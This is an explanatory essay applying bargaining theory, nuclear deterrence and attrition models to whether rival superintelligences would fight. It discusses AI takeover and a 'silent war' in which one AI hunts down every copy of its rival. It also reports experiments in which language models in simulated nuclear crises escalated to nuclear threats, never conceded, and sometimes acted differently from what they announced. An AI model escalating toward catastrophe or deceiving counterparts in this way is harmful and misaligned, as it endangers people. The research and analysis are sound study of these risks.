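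Even with complete information, immediate agreement depends on the rules of the bargaining. Osborne and Rubinstein show in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that if only A makes offers and neither side minds waiting, the two might never agree, with A demanding everything each time and B always refusing. If A ever offered B a share, B would take it as a sign of weakness and hold out for everything, so A has nothing to gain by offering one. Neither player can do better by changing strategy at any point. But if both sides mind waiting even slightly, A gets everything in the first round.

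Delay is also possible when both players lose the same fixed amount each round. If the amounts differ, the players agree immediately, and Rubinstein found that a player who makes the first offer and loses less per round gets the entire pie. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let each player take actions that affect the other between offers, as A and B would if they kept raiding each other's depots during the talks. This can produce several equilibria, some wasteful, even though neither player has private information.

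### How much does a war cost compared with the prize?

In Fearon's model, the costs of war are measured relative to the value of the prize. If war costs each side 10 units, the bargaining range is 20 units wide whether the prize is worth 100 units or 10,000, but that is 20% of the smaller prize and only 0.2% of the larger one. If A has a 70% chance of winning the larger prize, A's share has to be between 6,990 and 7,010 units for both sides to prefer settling.

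A range this narrow is easy to miss. If A thinks it has a 70.2% chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 69.8%, A won't accept less than 7,010 and B won't give up more than 6,990. Over the smaller reserve, their estimates would have to differ by 20 percentage points before the range disappeared. (How two rational agents could disagree about the odds is a question about private information.)

This ratio came up in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), an open discussion that followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's published debates about AI risk. One participant argued that two superintelligences could share the Earth because neither could be sure of destroying the other. Another replied that a war on Earth could use up only a tiny amount of resources compared with the universe the winner would get. On this view, a settlement is more plausible when two mature superintelligences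 meet in space after each has taken over a large part of the universe, because an all-out war could then destroy a significant fraction of what they both want.

The same participant expected the stronger side to attack if both knew who would win. The costly-lottery model doesn't quite imply this, because even a certain winner can gain by giving its rival part of what it would lose by fighting. But if the prize is a million units and the fight would use up only 10, the effort of negotiating, or even a tiny risk from leaving the rival alive, could easily outweigh the saving.

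The optimist answered that the result of a fight would be uncertain, and gave an example in which an agent is supposed to choose peace. If the agent fights, it has a 70% chance of keeping everything it values and a 30% chance of losing 99% of it, while peace guarantees it 60%. But fighting is worth 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 1% = 70.3% on average, so an agent that maximises expected utility would fight. Uncertainty about who will win gives both sides a reason to settle only if peace offers each of them more than its gamble is worth.

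A better reply from the same discussion is that some losses from war grow with the size of the prize. The losing AI might launch a few probes at close to the speed of light to warn any other civilisations about how its rival behaves. The winner would then find it harder to cooperate with any of those civilisations it met. An AI that expects to spread through the universe could lose a lot this way, even if the war damaged only one planet.

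Mature powers also have less reason to settle in some contests. If they are fighting over one star cluster and can keep the war small, their losses may be tiny compared with the prize.

### Gamblers, spiteful agents and prizes that can't be divided

Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake. Many agents are risk-averse, which means they would rather have 50 units for certain than an even chance of 100. This gives them a reason to settle even when war costs nothing. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning all 100 units in such a war. If both value a share at its square root, for example, the war is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 25 units, so both prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to fighting.

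A risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. If A and B are dividing 100 units and both value a share at the square of its size, each needs about 71 units to give up an even chance of winning all 100, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, because anyone who keeps betting their state on a coin flip will soon lose it, but he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might not share the usual human attitude to risk.

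Spite narrows the range in a different way. Suppose A and B each treat every unit the other has as a loss of *k* units to themselves. With the original reserve and costs of 10 each, the range for A's share is then:

| *k* | Range for A's share |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 to 80 |
| 0.5 | about 67 to 73 |
| 1 | None, because both sides are indifferent at 70 and disagree everywhere else |

When *k* is 1, the game is zero-sum, and the two sides no longer share an interest in avoiding the damage of war. Mild spite leaves room for a deal but makes the sides less likely to reach one.

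In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe two extreme cases. A purely spiteful agent only wants its rival to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. They think both are unlikely, but that weaker versions could arise by accident. For example, if developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can do well by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. An AI could also learn these traits from human behaviour that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

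Humans reject some deals that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A responder who only cared about money would accept a dollar out of 100. But Osborne and Rubinstein report in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that about half of proposers offered an even split, and only about 11% offered a dollar or nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this partly to a taste for fairness and partly to people's tendency to reject low offers that insult them.

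The remaining assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. If only one of them can have the reserve, giving it to A leaves B with nothing, which is worse than the 20 units B expects from fighting, and giving it to B is even worse for A. Fearon accepts that this could make war rational in principle but finds few convincing examples, because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When France and Prussia fell out over who should be king of Spain, two candidates could in principle have taken turns on the throne, but nobody at the time would have accepted that.

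Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, so the sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. If A has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 70 units from the draw instead of 60 from war, and B expects 30 instead of 20. This works for risk-seeking agents too, since the draw gives them the same gamble without the damage. But the loser of the draw might then decide to fight, which makes this a commitment problem.

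### The conditions that are left

Clifton and colleagues build on Fearon's work and list six conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility could still end up in costly conflict:

- **Private information:** an agent has some that it can't or won't disclose.
- **Inability to commit:** the agents can't credibly promise to stick to a cooperative outcome.
- **Indivisibility without a lottery:** they can't divide the prize and can't randomise over who gets it.
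- **A bad equilibrium:** they settle into an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one that was available.
- **Miscoordination:** they both hope for a good outcome but make choices that clash, such as incompatible commitments.
- **Fear of punishment for cooperating:** an agent refuses to cooperate because it thinks its rival may punish cooperators.

The list doesn't cover agents that miscalculate, because they aren't maximising expected utility in the relevant sense. It also leaves out conflicts with a purely spiteful agent, because no outcome is better than fighting for both the agent and its victim.

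Clifton and colleagues argue informally that the list is otherwise complete. They start with agents that are in equilibrium and so know each other's strategies. Suppose these agents also have complete information. Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that such agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium if it gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, and if they can make their commitments conditional on each other's and randomise together. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to make such commitments or unable to randomise together. If they lack complete information, another possible reason is that somebody has private information and doesn't disclose it.

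This accounts for every case in which there is no good equilibrium. When a good equilibrium exists, the agents may still end up in a bad one. In the stag hunt, for instance, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to go after a hare, each does best to go after a hare too, and they miss out on the stag. Clifton and colleagues think this outcome is unlikely, because agents that can coordinate on an equilibrium at all would probably coordinate on a good one.

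Rational agents don't have to be in equilibrium, though, because they may be wrong about each other's strategies. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each may have good reason to think the other will swerve. If neither swerves, the crash is a miscoordination, because each driver left open some chance of avoiding it.

The only other possibility is that at least one agent chooses a strategy that rules out every efficient equilibrium. An agent that can offer to cooperate if its rival does the same would normally have no reason to choose such a strategy. It might if it suspected that its rival punishes agents that make conditional offers and spares those that attack. Clifton and colleagues consider this implausible and include it only because it is consistent with rationality.

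## Does nuclear deterrence support the claim?

People who expect superintelligences to avoid war also point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected a nuclear war to ruin them, and they never fought one. If human leaders with poor information could avoid war, agents that are much better at prediction should find it easier. The comparison supports the idea that adversaries can avoid a fight when both foresee a disaster. But the two countries remained rivals for about four decades and kept the peace partly by running risks that could have ended very badly.

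### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is a situation in which an all-out nuclear war would destroy both sides, whoever started it. It deters an attack as follows:

1. Each side puts some of its weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, such as in submarines hidden at sea. This gives it a second strike, which means it can retaliate even after a surprise attack.
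2. Suppose A attacks and destroys 95% of B's 400 warheads. B still has 20, enough to destroy A's largest cities.
3. A would lose far more from this than it could gain by attacking, so it leaves B alone. B reasons the same way about A.
4. Because their second-strike forces are safe, neither side has to launch at the first sign of an attack. This makes war by mistake less likely.

Even a small chance that B would retaliate can deter A. If A would gain 100 from attacking and lose 10,000 from retaliation, it should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1%.

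Two superintelligences could be in a similar position if each had weapons or copies of itself that the other couldn't find. In A. Nobody's scenario of a silent war, the attacker waits until it has located every copy of its rival, so the rival can't strike back. It's hard to say how realistic this is. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the argument that even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) might leave dozens of a country's nuclear warheads intact, partly because the country can cut its command systems off from outside networks.

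The weak point of MAD is the threat to retaliate. Once A's missiles have destroyed B's cities, firing back doesn't save anyone. If B cares only about its own people, it has no reason to retaliate, and if A knows this, the threat isn't credible. The peace then isn't a subgame perfect equilibrium, because it depends on a threat that B would have no reason to carry out.

Perfect rationality doesn't make a threat to retaliate more believable, and may make it less so. A human leader might retaliate out of anger, and the enemy knows it. A perfectly rational agent with no desire for revenge would have to commit itself to retaliating beforehand, for example by handing the decision to a machine. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because they reduce human control.

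A threat of nuclear retaliation for a small attack is even harder to believe. In the 1950s, the United States threatened massive retaliation for many kinds of aggression. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, carrying out that threat over a minor invasion would have been suicidal. The Kennedy administration therefore switched to "flexible response", which meant preparing to fight at several levels short of all-out nuclear war.

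### Is nuclear war like tic-tac-toe?

The best-known version of the analogy comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*. A teenager hacks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war, and the computer comes close to launching real missiles. It then plays tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that good play always leads to a draw. It runs through its nuclear strategies, finds no winner, and concludes, "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play."

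In a nuclear war, the result with no winner is the worst one for both sides, so the film is right that such a war is not worth starting. A draw in tic-tac-toe, however, is halfway between a win and a loss and does no damage. This difference makes nuclear war a mixed-motive conflict. Unlike a tic-tac-toe player, each side can try to get its way by threatening a disaster that would also hurt itself.

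Nuclear powers also know less than tic-tac-toe players, who can see the whole board. A nuclear power can't see its rival's submarines or know how much risk that rival's leaders will accept. Some of this ignorance keeps the peace, because if both sides could see every submarine, both might lose the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Unlike tic-tac-toe players, who take turns, two governments in a crisis may have to decide at the same time, neither knowing what the other has ordered. A country also can't simply stop playing, because it would lose its deterrent if it scrapped its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war while keeping thousands of warheads ready for it.

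### A game with more than one rational result

Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, is a better model of a nuclear crisis. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver should do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. So there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and a third in which both choose at random. Suppose B drives on with probability *p*. A then gets −*p* on average by swerving and 1 − 101*p* by driving on. These are equal when *p* is 1%, and the same calculation applies to B. If both drive on 1% of the time, they crash on average once in every 10,000 games.

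If the loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 100, each player drives on only 0.1% of the time, and they crash once in a million games. So more destructive weapons can make war less likely, as supporters of deterrence believe, but the chance of war never reaches zero in this equilibrium.

Unlike a finite two-player zero-sum game, Chicken has no single value that both players can work out in advance. Its three equilibria are worth 1, −1 and −0.01 to A, and nothing about rationality determines which one the drivers will end up in. They may know the rules and each other's payoffs perfectly and still be unable to foresee who will give way. (Each would also like to be the first to make swerving impossible.)

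The optimists can reasonably reply that the drivers could toss a coin that both can see, with the loser swerving. Each driver would then get 0 on average, slightly better than if they chose separately at random. The agreement needs no outside enforcement, because if A loses the toss and expects B to drive on, A does best by swerving. However, a driver who thinks it can frighten the other into swerving every time has no reason to agree to a coin toss.

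### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose if the war would be suicide, but it can still threaten its opponent by taking a step that might lead to war by accident. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Brinkmanship means creating a shared risk like this and waiting for the other side to find it unbearable.

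Suppose B holds an island worth 100 to A. There is an 80% chance that B values it at 40 and a 20% chance that B values it at 200, and only B knows which. A can put its nuclear forces on a week-long alert that it can't call off early. If B leaves the island immediately, the danger passes. If B stays, there is a 0.5% chance of an accidental war in which each side would lose 10,000, so each side's expected loss is 50.

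B will leave if it values the island at 40 and stay if it values it at 200. On average, A gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 from the alert. Offering to buy the island for just over 40 would gain it only about 48. So A chooses the alert, even though a peaceful deal was available in most cases and both sides understand the danger. The chance of war is 20% of 0.5%, or one in a thousand. Fifty crises like this would carry about a 5% chance of nuclear war, even if neither side miscalculated in any of them.

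A would never have to run this risk if it knew how much B valued the island. If B valued it little, the alert would make B leave at once, and if B valued it highly, A wouldn't go on alert.

### What did the Cold War settle?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and broke up in 1991 without either superpower using a nuclear weapon against the other. In those years, they confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba and backed opposite sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea. Both governments understood that a nuclear war would be a disaster, but this didn't lead them to agree on who should govern Germany or Vietnam, or to stop building weapons. Deterrence prevented nuclear war, but the conflict continued until the Soviet Union collapsed for largely internal reasons.

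It's also unclear how safe deterrence was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 67% chance of getting through forty years without one. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding war would have been 45%. Payne warns of survivorship bias, since we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and chose not to recommend retaliation. The same year, a US wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that this shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear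 escalation.

Superintelligences might be much better at spotting false alarms, but this would remove only part of the risk in the island example, because A creates the danger on purpose.

Deterrence can even encourage smaller fights. If both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war over a border post, then seizing one looks fairly safe. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later, which killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. Critics of the usual account think it overestimates how stable the nuclear stalemate is, because a small fight can escalate. Either way, two superintelligences that couldn't destroy each other might spend a very long time on sabotage and proxy wars, with no decisive battle to end the contest.

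John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who proved the minimax theorem, reportedly drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear standoff. He is supposed to have favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is second-hand. It comes from Clay Blair's obituary in *Life* magazine, which dates the remark to 1950. The obituary appeared in February 1957, about two weeks after von Neumann died, so he could not correct it.

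According to Blair, von Neumann thought war with the Russians was inevitable. If so, a brilliant strategist made a confident forecast that was wrong. The argument for preventive war assumes that a rival will become more dangerous and that no agreement can restrain it, which is a commitment problem. It also shows how the claim that rational adversaries would end their conflict quickly can be used to argue for a massacre.

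### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to the race to build superintelligence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM assumes no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Each would threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, with anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much reason to race.

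A threat to sabotage an AI project is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage might prevent what the saboteur fears, whereas retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city. The main objections are that states might not know when to act, or might not dare to.

Progress towards superintelligence may be easier to hide than a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed superintelligence deterrence acknowledge. A state may miss a rival's breakthrough and act too late, or attack because it wrongly believes one has happened.

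AI development also has no obvious threshold for provoking an attack. A nuclear strike either happens or doesn't, while AI capabilities improve gradually, so a state could keep expanding its data centres without ever taking a step big enough to provoke one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a red line might be training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, but rivals would have to be able to monitor this and agree on what it meant. Delaney answers that vague limits can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. A saboteur could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show its rival where the limit was.

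The remaining doubt is whether the threat of attack is credible. China might not dare to attack data centres on American soil, and the United States might assume that China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its past "final warnings". The United States could also move its AI development into hardened underground sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that further progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make any such balance temporary. Peter Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that states have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree and expect national security officials to understand the stakes.

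Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, taking China as the state that feels threatened by an American project:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay US AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

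Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one person's guesses, but raising each to 80% would still give only about 51%.

MAIM concerns human governments trying to stop a superintelligence from appearing, so it provides little evidence about how superintelligences would treat each other. If it worked as intended, the two countries would develop AI together over years or decades, with each still able to sabotage the other. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and greater resilience over threats of preventive war, which would also mean managing the rivalry for a long time.

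### What happens when language models play nuclear crises?

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in simulated crises. In the most detailed of these experiments, Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, paired three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 329 turns in total, including one game by each model against a copy of itself.

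On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. When a player chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make it more severe. The opponent couldn't tell that the added severity was accidental.

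At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats against cities. Full strategic nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline, because it escalated much more readily when time was running out. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was winning with one turn left and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won.

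Payne's game gave the AIs little chance to settle, so it is weak evidence that capable AIs would rather fight. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory at the other's expense, and a big enough lead won the game. In the contest over mineral deposits, the instructions ruled out partial victory. Under the instructions for another scenario, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitating meant annihilation, which removes the second strike that deterrence depends on. A player that cared only about winning had no reason to concede anything under these rules.

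An experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that AI players' goals affect whether they use nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them choose their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. There were only a few runs of each version. The players could also describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu as in Payne's game, so it isn't clear whether that or the freedom to choose goals explains why the results differed from Payne's.

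Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training data instead. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war, so a model trained on their writing may learn to escalate. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with perfect rationality.

Other simulations have turned out differently. The Royal United Services Institute's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which models usually kept nuclear strikes limited. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. These outcomes look more like a long conflict than a quick settlement.

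The models also fall well short of perfect play in a more basic way, because they often answer the same prompt differently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

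A perfect player might randomise on purpose, as in Chicken, so inconsistent answers don't prove irrationality. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which only one side had nuclear weapons and only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. That result is harder to reconcile with perfect play, because the best move in a game doesn't depend on the language the player thinks in.

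Better reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that better reasoning ability didn't reduce catastrophic behaviour. So an AI can be good at thinking about its opponents without being inclined to make peace with them. To find out whether AIs would settle when settling is rational, researchers would need a game in which fighting destroys part of the prize and the players can agree to divide it, as in Fearon's model. Players in Payne's game can't make such an agreement.

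## How does private information start and prolong fighting?

In Fearon's model, there is always a split that both A and B prefer to war. But if A doesn't know how strong B is, A's best demand may be one that it knows could start a war.

### A risk worth taking

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and a war would destroy 10 units of each side's resources. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would win a war against a weak B with probability 0.8 and against a strong B with probability 0.4. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

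A weak B expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units from fighting, so it will let A take up to 90. A strong B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so it won't let A take more than 50. This leaves A with two sensible demands:

| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | B accepts and A gets 50 | B accepts and A gets 50 |
| 90 | B accepts and A gets 90 | B fights and A expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 |

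Let *q* be the probability that B is weak. If A demands 90, it gets 90*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 60*q* on average, which is more than 50 whenever *q* is above one third. A then demands 90 and fights every strong B it meets. If *q* is one half, A gets 60 on average instead of 50, and half of these disputes end in war.

Economists call this screening, because B's answer shows A which type it is facing. The choice between the two demands is a risk-return trade-off. Fearon proved that, under very broad conditions, A's best demand carries some chance of war if A can't find out what B knows and doesn't have too much to lose from fighting. With more to lose, A would need to be surer that B was weak before demanding 90. If fighting cost A 50 units instead of 10, for example, it would have to be more than 60% sure.

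Asking B whether it is strong would not help A, because a weak B would gain 40 units by saying yes. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". As Fearon explains, German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give this warning whether or not it was true.

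A may take the same gamble even if both sides agree on its chance of winning. Suppose A would win half the time against either type, and a weak B would suffer 40 units of damage in a war, while a strong B would suffer only 10. A weak B would let A take 90, a strong B would let it take 60, and fighting either is worth 40 to A. A should then demand 90 whenever *q*, the chance that B is weak, is above 40%.

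### Can a better procedure guarantee peace?

Some bargaining failures don't depend on the rules of the bargaining, but letting A make only a single demand seems like an unfair test of rational bargaining. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that in most models of this kind, B can only accept the first offer or go to war, so the two sides never exchange counteroffers.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known result of this kind in 1983. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale would benefit both. They showed that if both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and nobody else subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more,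 and only then.

Each side can gain by misstating what the object is worth to it. A buyer has no reason to do this if it pays exactly what the object is worth to the seller, because what it says then doesn't affect the price. Similarly, a seller has no reason to exaggerate if it receives exactly what the object is worth to the buyer. But if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, then under both rules the buyer would pay 40, the seller would receive 70, and somebody else would have to provide the other 30.

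If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. About 44% of the worthwhile sales never happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the total gain.

Bargaining in general can therefore fail no matter how clever the bargainers are. The theorem doesn't apply directly to war, though. Slantchev (2003) notes in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* that it relies on uncertainty about whether a deal would benefit both sides, whereas adversaries who both lose by fighting can always gain by settling.

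However, a similar problem arises when B's strength is secret. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give both types of B the same share, or B would claim to be whichever type got more. A strong B needs at least 50 units, so A could get at most 50. But A can expect 70 from fighting a weak B and 30 from fighting a strong one, or 30 + 40*q* on average. If *q* is above one half, this is more than 50, and A would rather fight than take part. So if B is probably weak, no mediator or algorithm can guarantee peace unless it can check what B says. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) reports that other researchers have reached the same conclusion by applying Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to war.

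When only B's costs are secret, there is a peaceful procedure that everyone would accept. Giving A 60 units and B 40 satisfies a strong B, and A gets more than the 40 units it would get by fighting. But if A can choose its own demand, it may prefer to risk a fight by demanding 90.

### Why doesn't the first refusal end the war?

Once B has refused to give up 90 units, A knows that B is strong. A could then demand only 50, and B would accept. But a weak B that expected this would also refuse the first demand and wait for the better deal.

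This is an example of the Coase conjecture. If a seller can't commit to keeping its price high, customers will wait for a discount, and the seller ends up charging a low price almost immediately. The same thing happens in war when only the costs of fighting are secret. In one of Fearon and Jin's examples, a war lasts at most three months if one side makes an offer every month, and at most three days if it makes an offer every day. This suggests that superintelligences that could exchange offers every millisecond would hardly fight at all.

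Secret strength has a different effect because it changes what A would get by fighting on. In the original example, A can get 70 by fighting a weak B, while a strong B won't give up more than 50. If A lowers its demand from 90 to 60, only a weak B will accept, so A would get 60 from a rival it could have fought for 70. A therefore has little reason to lower its demand quickly, and a weak B that expects a lower demand has little reason to give in.

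Fearon and Jin found that even a small secret about strength can prolong a war. They returned to the example in which daily offers ended the war within three days, but supposed that a strong type would have a 51% chance of winning if the war ended in outright victory, and a weak type 49%. With daily offers, the average war then lasted about three months.

In another of their examples, rebels are too few to overthrow a government. The government would need three years on average to crush weak rebels and could never crush strong ones. It starts out 75% sure that the rebels are weak. Fighting wastes only a tenth of what the two sides are disputing. Even with weekly offers, the average war lasts three years, and some last more than eight.

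*Long Wars* (Sjostrom 2023) shows that this kind of delay is unavoidable under the "lemons condition", which holds when A would rather fight to the end than start with an offer generous enough for both types of B to accept. In the example with 100 units, this is true whenever *q* is above one half. The expected length of the war then has a minimum above zero, even if negotiating takes no time. The published version (Baliga and Sjostrom 2026) calculates a lower bound on the expected length and explains that A will concede a large share only to a B that has proved its strength by fighting for long enough.

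To see roughly how long this takes, suppose a weak B has a 5% chance of collapsing in each month of fighting, and ignore its other losses. A wouldn't knowingly leave a weak B more than 30 units, because A could get the other 70 by fighting. A strong B holds out for 50. A weak B gains by imitating a strong one if its chance of surviving until A gives in is above 60%, since 60% of 50 is 30. Its chance of surviving ten months is just below 60%, so it would rather take 30 units than fight that long. A strong B therefore has to fight for about ten months to show that it is strong. Faster negotiators can't shorten this, because the time needed depends on how quickly a weak B would collapse.

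### Learning from battles

A also learns from the fighting. Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) replaced the single lottery of earlier models with a war in which the two sides bargain as they fight and either may collapse. In Slantchev's similar model, the sides exchange offers between battles, but only B knows how likely each side is to win a battle.

To look strong, a weak B can refuse offers, but it can't fake victories for long. But luck plays a large part in any one battle, so A learns slowly from fighting. Suppose A wins each battle with probability 0.6 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong, and at first thinks the two are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each victory multiplies the odds that B is weak by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each defeat divides them by 1.5. To be 95% sure either way, A needs its victories and defeats to differ by eight, which takes 37 battles on average.

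Offers can be much more informative. Slantchev analysed a case with three types of B and found that, if both sides are patient enough, the war lasts for at most two battles:

1. A makes an offer that only a weak B accepts.
2. After a battle, a moderately strong B makes an offer that A accepts. A very strong B makes one that it knows A will reject.
3. After another battle, A makes an offer that a very strong B accepts.

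More types would mean more battles. Wars also last longer when the types differ more in strength, because A has more to gain by telling them apart.

Slantchev's "principle of convergence" is that fighting stops being useful once the sides can learn nothing more from it. They only have to agree on the odds of winning, not on who will win.

In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon also describes how learning from a rival's offers pushes fully rational sides to settle quickly. But real wars often go on for years without any serious offers, and then end suddenly at a peace conference. Fearon and Jin suggest that sides avoid serious offers because conceding something makes them look weak, and the enemy may respond by demanding more. Without serious offers, the sides can learn only from the battlefield, which is much slower.

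### Waiting for the other side to give in

Some conflicts have no decisive battles. In a war of attrition, both sides lose resources until one gives up. Suppose A and B both want all 100 units, and each uses up 1 unit a day until one gives up. The one that gives up gets nothing, and the other gets the prize.

Neither agent can safely plan to quit on a particular day. If B knew that A would quit on day 30, B would wait until then, so A would do better to quit immediately. In an equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each has to quit at a random time.

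Let *h* be the chance that the rival gives in on any one day. An agent that holds out for another day loses 1 unit and has a chance *h* of winning 100. It chooses at random only if holding out and quitting are equally good, so 100*h* = 1, and *h* is 1%. In general, *h* = *c*/*V*, where *c* is what each side loses per day and *V* is the value of the prize.

Either side can quit, so the chance that the contest ends on a given day is about 2%. It lasts 50 days on average, with about a 5% chance of lasting more than 150. Each side uses up 50 units on average, so together they waste as much as the prize is worth. If each side used up 1 unit a second instead of 1 a day, the contest would last 50 seconds on average, but they would waste just as much.

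These agents have complete information, and they also have equilibria in which one gives in immediately because it expects that the other never will. With private information, the same sort of delay can arise without deliberate randomising. If each agent keeps secret how much it values the prize, and agents that value it more hold out longer, neither can predict when the other will quit.

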